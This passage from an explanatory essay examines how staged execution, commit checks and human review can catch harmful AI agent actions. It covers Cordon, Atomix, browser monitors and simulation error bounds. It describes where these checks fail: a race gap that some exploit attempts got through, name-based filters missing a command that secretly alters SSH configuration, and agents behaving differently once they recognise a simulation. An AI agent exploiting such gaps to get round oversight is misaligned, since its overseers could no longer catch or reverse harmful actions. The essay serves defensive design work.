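If the company approved each tool call separately, someone would approve the change to the table before the agent had written any emails. Each step might look fine, but 30 of the customers have no email address on file, so the company would move them to a new plan without telling them. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the changed rows with the emails while it's still possible to cancel both.

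*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays both. It treats the task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that succeed or fail together. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly defines an agent's task as one whose results become final only if they meet the required conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for them.

Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It applies edits to a separate version of the files, called shadow state. If the agent reads the table again, it gets the 230 new entries, while the company's billing program still gets the old ones. When the agent tries to send an email, Cordon puts the message in an outbox instead. The outbox records each message's destination, content, any approval and whether Cordon has released it.

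Cordon also records the lineage of each change or message, meaning the earlier results it came from. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and puts the summary in a chat message. A filter that searches the message for the key may miss it if the agent encoded or reworded it, but the lineage still connects the message to the log.

In the customer task, lineage would connect every email to the table, which could cause false alarms. If the table has a column of confidential notes and Cordon tracks the file as a single object, all 200 emails might count as derived from confidential data, even if the agent never used the notes.

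When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the transaction as a whole. In symbols, the rule for committing is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Transaction T can commit only if it is valid under the current constraints C (what the user wants, what the agent is allowed to do and the system's policy), its outside effects E are still pending, and Cordon can still undo its writes W and deletions D. Each approval applies only to a particular transaction, action, destination and period, so approving these emails wouldn't let the agent send others next week.

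In the example, the reviewer notices the 30 missing emails and has the agent restore those rows. Cordon then writes a commit manifest, which lists the exact file changes and messages about to become final. Finally, Cordon updates the real table and releases the 200 emails.

The release can't be completely all-or-nothing. If the computer crashes after 120 emails have gone out, Cordon can still finish or reverse the change to the table, but it can't recall the emails. After a restart, it checks the outbox for messages still waiting to be sent. It doesn't resend a message already marked as sent unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If it's unclear whether a message was sent, Cordon records the case for a person to resolve.

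### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that led an agent towards a harmful action. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, including leaking a secret, changing a sensitive file and deleting many files at once. Without any defence, the harmful action took effect in all 45 tasks. The existing defences blocked it in 14, detected it only afterwards in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon blocked it before commit in all 45.

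This comparison probably favours Cordon. The researchers adapted nine other defences and tested each on its own five tasks. The 14 successes are the combined total, so the test doesn't show how well several defences would work together. The tasks also focused on the risks Cordon was designed to catch. Because every task was harmful, a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45.

Results on harmless tasks suggest that Cordon doesn't simply block everything. On part of a customer-service test, the agent completed 90 percent of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. It completed every task in a command-line set both with and without Cordon.

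The researchers also measured the cost on the 45 harmful tasks, with different policies for answering Cordon's approval requests:

| | Mean time per task (seconds) | Model calls, all tasks | Approval requests, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 | 162 | 0 |
| Cordon, requests approved | 31.35 | 119 | 45 |
| Cordon, requests rejected | 23.64 | 125 | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed answers | 31.12 | 127 | 40 |

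About one request per task is a light burden, but these tasks were chosen for their risks, so they don't measure how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took 24.6 to 27.9 percent less time with Cordon than without it. Chen and colleagues attribute this reduction to Cordon cutting some harmful runs short. A harmless task would have nothing to cut short, so it might well take longer with Cordon. Cordon's own processing accounted for 22 to 23 percent of the running time.

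The figures also imply that, when every request was approved, the wait averaged only 12 or 13 seconds per task. Reading 200 emails at 5 seconds each would take almost 17 minutes. A reviewer could read a random 20 instead, but if four of the 200 were wrong, the sample would have about a 35 percent chance of including at least one of them. A program could compare every email with the customer's row in the table, leaving the reviewer to judge whether the message itself was right.

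Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back a failed attempt's changes, and the agent's job could then resume correctly in all 15 trials. Two common ways of restoring files with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, failed in all 15 because they left extra files behind. Adding a step to remove those files raised the number of successes to 12.

Cordon can roll back quickly because it copies the working folder before running a command, but this means commands take longer to start in a large project. YoloFS avoids much of this delay by copying only the files the agent changes.

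### What a copy can't hold

Cordon can copy the customer table because it's a file on the company's own computer. If the table were in another company's online service, Cordon would have to hold the edit as an outside effect, and the agent would see the old entries when it read the table again. Cordon blocks tools whose effects it can't observe, or records that they are outside its protection.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether a system can delay or undo them:

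- **Bufferable effects**, such as writing a local file, can wait until commit.
- **Reversible effects**, such as booking a refundable hotel room, happen at once, and the system tries to undo them if the task fails.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as sending an email or transferring money, wait until commit because nothing can undo them afterwards.

In one Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately so that the agent receives real confirmations, but it holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, and other customers can't book the room in the meantime. The same can happen when a user rejects the result of this kind of preview.

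In a test, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that the agent shouldn't have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This protection depends on developers classifying each tool correctly. If someone marks an email tool as reversible, Atomix will send the message immediately.

Holding an action back also hides its consequences. While a payment waits in the outbox, nobody can find out whether the bank would decline it. If the agent's next step depends on how customers reply to an email, the company has to send the email and start a new transaction when the replies arrive. A language model could write likely replies, but the reviewer would then be judging a prediction again.

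Reading can be irreversible too. Once an agent has read a password, discarding its file changes won't make the password secret again. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed YoloFS to prompt the user before the agent reads files in sensitive locations.

### When something changes between the check and the action

The real data can change during a careful review. Suppose the reviewer spends 20 minutes on the customer table, and meanwhile a colleague records that one customer has cancelled. If the system then replaced the real table with the agent's copy, it would erase the cancellation. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true, although it may have been changed since, accidentally or deliberately.

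*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this problem in 66 tasks from an existing test of agents in banking, travel and office work, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information from an earlier one that could have gone out of date. The opportunity for the problem is therefore common, but this count doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong.

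The first defence reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, but it reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second, an automatic monitor, caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the tasks' reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. The third combined two tool calls into one operation, which cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one set of tasks.

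Together, the defences reduced the share of executed runs with the flaw from 12 to 8 percent. If these are shares of the 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks, which is weak evidence of an improvement. It's unclear why only 12 percent of the runs were flawed when 55 of the 66 plans were. Shortening the gap was a clearer success, but a team can't combine two calls this way if a person has to review the first result before the second call.

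Web pages can change while an agent is deciding what to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. Depending on the page, the layout shifted, a price or other value changed, or a login code expired. All ten agents acted on outdated information in some of these cases. Three avoided the layout errors because they identified buttons through the page's code instead of their position on the screen, but they still made mistakes when a price changed.

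The researchers then added a monitor to one of the agents. It recorded changes to the page while the agent was deciding, and checked the record just before the agent acted. If anything relevant had changed, the monitor cancelled the action and alerted the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it, over ten runs of each case. A written instruction to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

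The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each action, while the language model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to choose one. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action, and five of 2,000 attempts to exploit it succeeded.

The monitor can also stop an agent needlessly, for instance when an advertisement refreshes. On a page with constantly changing prices, the agent might rarely be able to act. The test counted only whether the agent made the error, so a monitor that cancelled every action would also have had a perfect score.

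### Checking again at commit

The system can check whether the customer table has changed during a long review. When it copies the table for the preview, it stores a hash, a short code computed from the table's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the table. Just before commit, it computes the hash of the real table again and stops if the two differ.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that edit documents and spreadsheets. It stores the original file's hash with each proposed edit. If the file no longer matches the hash, the system treats the edit as stale and sets it aside for someone to reconcile. Because it checks the file itself, it can catch changes that Terraform's check on saved plans would miss.

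Checking the whole file can cause many needless refusals. Suppose people edit the table at random times, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that nobody edits it during a review is:

chance of no edit = e^(−t/m)

Here t is the length of the review and m is the average time between edits. With t = 20 minutes and m = 30 minutes, the chance of getting through the review without an edit is about 51 percent, so the system would refuse almost half of the commits. If it checked only the 200 rows the agent had changed, and people's edits were spread evenly over all 5,000 rows, an edit would affect those 200 rows only once every 750 minutes on average. The chance would then rise to about 97 percent.

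*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a more selective check for program files. The system compares the version the agent started from, the current version and the agent's edited version. It merges changes to different lines, but if two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole commit before altering any real file.

A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. For example, one agent may rename a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. The system can therefore test the merged copy before committing it. In the customer task, a colleague might record a cancellation in a separate file that the agent had read but not changed. The table would pass its check, but one of the emails would be wrong.

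To catch this, the system has to check what the agent read as well as what it changed. Atomix cancels a waiting transaction if an earlier transaction has updated something it read. The check depends on developers correctly declaring what each tool reads. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a missing or overly narrow declaration can let a stale result through.

The final check also has to happen in the same step as the change. Otherwise someone could edit the table between the check and the change, as with the 0.13-second gap in the browser. Many databases can prevent this with conditional updates, for example by changing a row only if its version number is still 7. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar feature for browsers. An agent would submit a click with a condition, and the browser would perform the click only if the condition still held.

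After a refusal, the agent has to account for the new version, which current agents often do badly. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paused coding agents partway through their tasks and continued each run twice, once with no change and once after changing something that mattered to the task. All 17 agents did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra did best in both conditions, but its success rate fell from 67 percent to 25 percent. When the change made the agent's earlier information out of date, no agent succeeded in both versions of any run.

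Part of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since an agent could have new requirements to meet and other people's work to preserve. But some failures would be easy to miss. In one case, the agent removed a feature that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 of the original tests still passed. So when the system refuses a commit, starting again from a fresh copy and reviewing the whole result seems safer than having the agent patch the old copy, even if the review takes another 20 minutes.

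## How far a preview can be trusted: the cases compared

A staged copy of a customer table can stop matching the real table during a review, much as a drawn robot arm can stop matching the real arm during a transmission delay. The table below compares the seven cases. If a case covered several systems, its row describes only the one named.

| Case | Who chooses the action | Basis of the preview | What it omits | When reality disagrees |
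|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom robot | The operator | The operator's commands, a model of the arm and the camera calibration | Contact, and any movement of other objects | The arm carries on, and the operator sees the gap one round trip later |
| Teleprogramming and ROTEX | The operator, with the robot adjusting the details | A simulated worksite with simulated contact or sensor readings | Anything missing from the modelled worksite | The robot corrects small errors; in teleprogramming it stops and reports large ones |
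| Johns Hopkins planner | The operator sets waypoints and a planner fills in the route | The satellite's design model and features that people marked in photographs | Unmarked objects, and forces | The arm carries on to the end of the plan or step unless the operator pauses it |
| Terraform plan | An engineer or agent writes the configuration, and Terraform works out the actions | The configuration and a refreshed record of managed resources | Resources outside the record, and the data inside databases | Terraform stops at an error without undoing earlier steps, but a harmful change may succeed |
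| Diff from a coding agent | The agent | The present text and the proposed text | What the code does when it runs | The diff gives no warning, so somebody has to notice the damage |
| Gecko | The agent | Tool descriptions, the user's request and a written record of the simulated state | Hidden or fast-changing data | The agent reads the real result and may change its next call |
| Cordon | The agent | Real commands run on a copy, with outside messages on hold | Services it can't observe, and replies from outside | Cordon discards an invalid transaction, but can't recall messages after release |

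Chen and colleagues, who built Cordon, give a precise way to describe what an omission costs. They write H for the full history of an agent's work and π(H) for the part of it that a particular check can see. Two histories look identical to the check when

π(H) = π(H′)

If a harmful case and a harmless one look the same to the check, it can't reliably decide whether to let the action through. The same applies to a person looking at a preview, as with the missing tool holder at Johns Hopkins and the unset variable in the clean-up script. More careful reading can't help when the preview doesn't show the difference, unless the reader knows something that the preview doesn't contain.

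### Six kinds of mismatch

Model mismatch has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A preview can start from the wrong state. At Johns Hopkins, the modelled satellite was a few millimetres out of place, so each previewed movement was correct only for the modelled position.

An object can also be missing altogether, like the tool holder, which leaves the operator no modelled position to compare with the video.

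Even if a preview places every object correctly, it may mispredict what an action does because its rules for how things change are wrong. For example, if Gecko's checks miss an unsuitable value such as "Apple Inc.", the simulator may return a made-up share price where the real service would return an error.

Drift makes a correct preview outdated, as when the engineer in HashiCorp's demonstration saved a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket and then deleted the bucket.

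Other people may react to the action itself. Cordon can show a reviewer 200 emails about a new price plan before it sends them, but it can't show how customers will respond, and some may cancel. Checking the customer table again just before commit would catch cancellations that had already happened, but not those the emails would cause.

Finally, the system may carry out a different action from the one in the preview. With JPL's preview display, an operator could rehearse a task by hand and then do it by hand on the real robot, but the two attempts would never be quite the same. Sending the robot the recorded rehearsal would avoid this. Saved Terraform plans avoid it too. HashiCorp guarantees that the changes Terraform applies match the approved ones, even on another machine or at a later time, but it doesn't guarantee their results.

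Several kinds of mismatch can be present at once, and they may hide one another. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the gap between a real and a simulated result into two parts:

real result − simulated result = response error + state-displacement error

The response error is the difference between what the real system and the simulator would produce if both started from the real state. The state-displacement error is the difference between what the simulator would produce from the real state and what it does produce from the state it has reached on its own.

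Suppose a preview assumes that a server has 212 old log files and that deleting each one frees 0.20 gigabytes. It predicts that deleting them all will free 42.4 gigabytes. Only 180 files are left, but each frees 0.25 gigabytes, so the deletion frees 45. The response error is 180 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 9 gigabytes, and the state-displacement error is (180 − 212) × 0.20 = −6.4 gigabytes. These errors partly cancel, leaving a gap of 2.6 gigabytes, so a team that compared only the totals would think the preview was accurate. If the server did have 212 files next time, the preview would have the right file count but a worse prediction, 10.6 gigabytes too low.

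### How errors build up over several steps

A preview of a long job can go wrong gradually, because each simulated result affects the next. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, has a standard bound on this kind of error, called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002, and Lobel and Parr (2024) proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

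We measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a preview gives a command a 90 percent chance of success and the real chance is 88 percent, the distance is 0.02. The remaining 0.98 is their overlap, the probability that the two sets share.

If the preview and the real system start in the same state, their overlap is 1. If each step's predicted distribution is off by at most ε in total variation, at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step. After H steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^H, so the total variation distance is at most

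1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

For ε = 0.02 and H = 20, the limit is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33, while the simpler expression Hε gives 0.40. For H = 100, the tighter limit is about 0.87, while Hε gives 2, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

A limit of 0.33 means the preview's probability for any outcome after 20 steps could be wrong by up to 33 percentage points. If the preview gives a 1 percent chance that data has been lost, the real chance could be as high as 34 percent. The real error may be much smaller, since later actions can cancel out a mistake's effects. But Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the limit, so no formula based only on ε and H can give a tighter one.

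In a software version of their example, an agent's login has a 2 percent chance of expiring at each step, after which nothing works, and the preview assumes that it never expires. After 20 steps, the preview still shows the job on track, while the real job has a 33 percent chance of having failed. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvement has to come from training simulators differently, because a better analysis of the same errors won't help.

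The lemma usually appears as a limit on the error in total reward. That error can grow with the square of the number of steps, because an early mistake can affect every later reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than 10 steps at a time.

Using a preview to choose between plans can cause a loss larger than the preview's own error. Lobel and Parr show that the plan that looks best in an inaccurate model can be worse than the best plan by up to twice the model's error. Suppose the predicted success rates can be off by up to 10 percentage points. Plan A would succeed 70 percent of the time but the model predicts 61, and plan B would succeed 52 percent of the time but the model predicts 62. An agent that trusts the model picks B, which succeeds 18 points less often. Gecko, which lets an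 agent revise its plan until the simulated result passes, may run a similar risk, because a plan can pass by exploiting an error in the simulation.

### Why an accuracy score doesn't give ε

The limit of 0.33 depends on three conditions. The first is that the preview and the real job start from the same state, or at least the same distribution of states, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) specifies. If the starting distributions are a distance δ apart, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − ε)^H. With δ = 0.10, the limit for the 20-step job rises from 0.33 to 0.40. Drift during a long review has this effect because the real job then starts from a different state than the preview did.

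The agent also has to choose its actions by the same rule in the simulation and in real use. An agent that recognises a simulation and behaves more cautiously there breaks this condition, however good the simulator is.

The hardest condition to meet is that the bound ε must hold in every state. The Johns Hopkins preview showed a clear path through the tool holder where the real arm was almost certain to hit something. The error for that one step was close to 1, so the formula would put no useful limit on the error of the whole plan.

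Accuracy scores are averages, so a model with a good score can still make large errors. Suppose that of 10,000 recorded commands, 9,800 only read files and 200 delete them. A model that predicted every read correctly and every deletion incorrectly would score 98 percent. Luo and colleagues write that the maximum error is "not easily achieved or assessed" in practice.

Other versions of the lemma use an average error but place conditions on it. Luo and colleagues describe one that adds a penalty for the difference between the agent's choices and those of whoever produced the recorded data. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states that the agent's own choices lead to in the simulation. A score from a public test set meets neither condition unless the agent behaves much like the one in the test.

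An exact-match score also measures something different from total variation. A perfect model of a fair coin has an ε of zero, but its guesses for individual tosses will be right only half the time.

A team can learn more from its own records. If a preview were wrong about 2 percent of deletions, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting 150 in a row right. A run of 150 correct previews would be fairly good evidence of an error rate below 2 percent, as long as future deletions resemble the recorded ones. The team would need a separate run for each kind of action and might never collect 150 examples of the rare, drastic ones.

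### Where the analogy with robots breaks down

The phantom robot showed operators the effects of their own commands. An operator who steered it towards a panel by mistake could recognise the mistake at once because they knew where they had meant to go. A preview of an agent's work instead shows the agent's decisions. The supervisor knows what they asked for, but if the agent proposes something surprising, they have to work out whether it is an error or a sensible step they hadn't thought of.

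JPL's "preview auto" mode, in which the operator watched a motion that planners had prepared, is a closer precedent. But as Kim and colleagues describe it, JPL intended the planners to verify each motion beforehand with collision-detection software, so the operator's preview was a second check. An agent's supervisor may be the first to check a plan, which the agent may have written only seconds earlier.

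Kazanzides and colleagues distinguish a predictive display, which simulates what a command will do, from a commanded display, which only marks where the operator has told the robot to go. Their red ring, drawn at the cutter's commanded position, is a commanded display. Many systems implement the two in the same way, though. The difference hardly matters for an arm moving through free space, because the arm normally goes where the operator sends it. It can matter a lot in software. A diff resembles a commanded display because it shows the instruction `rm -rf "$target"` but not which folder the command will delete. Gecko predicts the command's effect, while Cordon determines it by running the command on a copy.

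The delay also has a different origin. The communication link imposes it on a robot's operator, whereas an agent's supervisor adds it on purpose by asking to approve each action. In several of the experiments, previews made the robot operator's work faster, which could justify using them. Previewing an agent's actions usually slows the work, so the justification has to be the mistakes it prevents, which are much harder to measure than time saved.

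Software has one large advantage in staged execution, which means trying a command on a copy first. Nobody can make an exact copy of a satellite for this purpose. When a copy is possible, errors in the preview's rules for how the system changes are much less of a concern, because the real program supplies those rules. The copy can still drift from the original or leave something out.

### The time it takes to review an agent

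An agent can act much faster than a person can read. Suppose it takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would then take 200 minutes, so a company would need four reviewers to keep up. With only one reviewer, and an agent that waited for each decision, the same 600 actions would take 260 minutes, or about 138 actions an hour.

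A person could instead review whole tasks. If the 600 actions form 30 tasks of 20 actions, and each task takes two minutes to review, the reviews take an hour and one person can just keep up. The time saved depends on each task containing many actions. When the reviewer approved everything in Chen and colleagues' tests, the agent made 119 model calls and 45 approval requests, or about 2.6 calls per request. If each call produced one action, 600 actions at that rate would still require about 227 approvals, which would take 76 minutes at 20 seconds each.

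Batching also has drawbacks. Two minutes for 20 actions is only six seconds per action, so part of the time saved may come from less careful reading. Rejecting a batch can waste a lot of good work, because later actions may depend on the faulty one. The first actions in the batch also wait longer before commit, which leaves more time for drift. If a model predicts the results instead of a system running the commands on a copy, the limit on accumulated error reaches 0.33 over a batch of 20, even with an ε of 0.02.

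A company could instead review only the actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and messages. If these make up 5 percent of the total, the reviewer has 30 an hour and can spend a full minute on each with half an hour left. But somebody has to decide which actions belong in that 5 percent, and a command's name may not reveal it. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, an agent investigating a checkout problem reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine but also adds data to a configuration path for SSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. A filter that sorted commands by name would probably let it through. Cordon runs the command on a copy, detects the change to a sensitive location and blocks the command. Sorting actions by their effects is safer, but it works only when the system can detect those effects before they become real.

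Automatic checks can handle all 600 actions without fatigue. In another test case, a clean-up command stays inside a folder the agent is allowed to use, so a rule about folders would permit it. Cordon counts the pending deletions, finds that they exceed a set limit and cancels them. Such a limit is useful but crude. A limit of 100 files would stop the harmless removal of 5,000 temporary files but allow the deletion of the one record that an accounting program needed. If a check wrongly stopped 2 percent of the actions, the reviewer would get 12 false alarms an hour. Handling them would take only four minutes at 20 seconds each, but the reviewer might come to expect the next alarm to be false too.

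An automatic check is also less independent than it seems if it shares a model with the preview. At Johns Hopkins, for example, neither the collision check nor the simulated arm accounted for the tool holder. In Zhang and colleagues' main tests of Gecko, one model planned the tool calls, simulated the responses and judged the result. That makes sense in an experiment, but it would be risky for a company to approve actions this way, because a single error about how a tool works could go undetected through all three stages.

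Combining methods would probably make the best use of a reviewer's time. Programs could check everything, a staged copy could show the effects, and a person could review the few actions that are both serious and hard to undo. None of the studies compared this combination with having a person review each action, so its benefit is still a matter of judgement.

### Which safeguards the cases support

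Four safeguards appear in both the robotics and the software cases. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | Where it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark what the preview didn't simulate | Gaps that the designers know about | Gaps that nobody knows about | Common in software design, but none of the studies tested its effect on reviewers |
| Take short steps | Errors that build up, and damage from a bad plan | Actions that nobody can divide or undo | The error bound, and agents that did worse when they had to follow a complete simulated plan |
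| Compare the prediction with the outcome | A wrong starting state or wrong rules of change | Faults that don't affect the measurement | The cutting monitor detected 95 of 99 visible faults |
| Stop on disagreement | Drift, and faults that would get worse | Actions that are unsafe to leave half done | The browser monitor prevented the error in all 14 test cases |

Terraform marks gaps in its preview with "known after apply", but Cordon may leave some unmarked. To save time, its snapshots leave out certain folders, including `.git`, which holds a project's version history. Chen and colleagues don't describe any warning about this on the approval screen. If a command damaged the history, the list of staged changes might not show it, so the reviewer should at least know that the list doesn't cover that folder.

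Marking a gap is harder when nobody knows what is missing. In the Johns Hopkins display, the satellite's design model was yellow and the insulation reconstructed from photographs was red. The display could also have shaded any space that no camera had surveyed. That wouldn't have revealed the tool holder, but it might have made operators less likely to assume the space was empty.

Short steps limit how far a preview can go wrong before someone checks it against reality. With ε = 0.02, a preview can be off by at most about 0.10 after five steps and 0.33 after 20. The Johns Hopkins "Step" function applied the same idea to a robot arm. But Chen and colleagues' argument for Cordon seems to count against short steps, because approving each step separately can hide harm that is visible only in the whole task.

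The two ideas are compatible if steps are executed one at a time but approved together. An agent can work on a staged copy, reading the real result of each command before it chooses the next, so little prediction error builds up. A person or program can then review all the changes before they are committed. This isn't possible when a step has to reach the outside world before the agent can continue, such as a payment that the bank may decline. In that case, somebody has to approve the step by itself, without seeing how the rest of the task will turn out.

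Comparing a prediction with the outcome works best when the system doesn't directly control what is measured. The Johns Hopkins robot pressed its blade against a panel with a set force while sliding it along a seam. If the model had the panel at the wrong angle, the force could still read correctly because the controller kept adjusting it. The blade's position revealed the error because the blade followed the real surface rather than the modelled one. A cut along one straight seam could reveal the tilt in only one direction, and the computer could measure the other only after the blade turned a corner.

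An agent's supervisor can apply the same principle. After an agent deletes old log files, the supervisor would learn more by testing whether the accounting program can still open its records than from the server's confirmation of the deletion, because the agent didn't set out to affect the accounting program.

The measured value also has to change when the fault occurs. For the soft insulation hat, the Johns Hopkins robot used a rotating blade, which met so little resistance that measuring force was no longer useful. The group proposed using the camera instead. The insulation bends into a V around the blade's shaft, and the angle of the V shows whether the blade is too shallow or too deep.

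Stopping is usually sensible when a comparison reveals a disagreement, but only if the system can stop safely. A blade can rest in a half-finished cut, but ROTEX's arm couldn't have paused while the floating object drifted past, and a Terraform run that stops after deleting a database leaves the company without one. Cordon's rules for recovering from a crash account for this. If a transaction has been prepared but there is no record of a command running, Cordon can cancel it automatically. If a command has partly run, Cordon leaves the decision to a person because it can't establish how far the command got.
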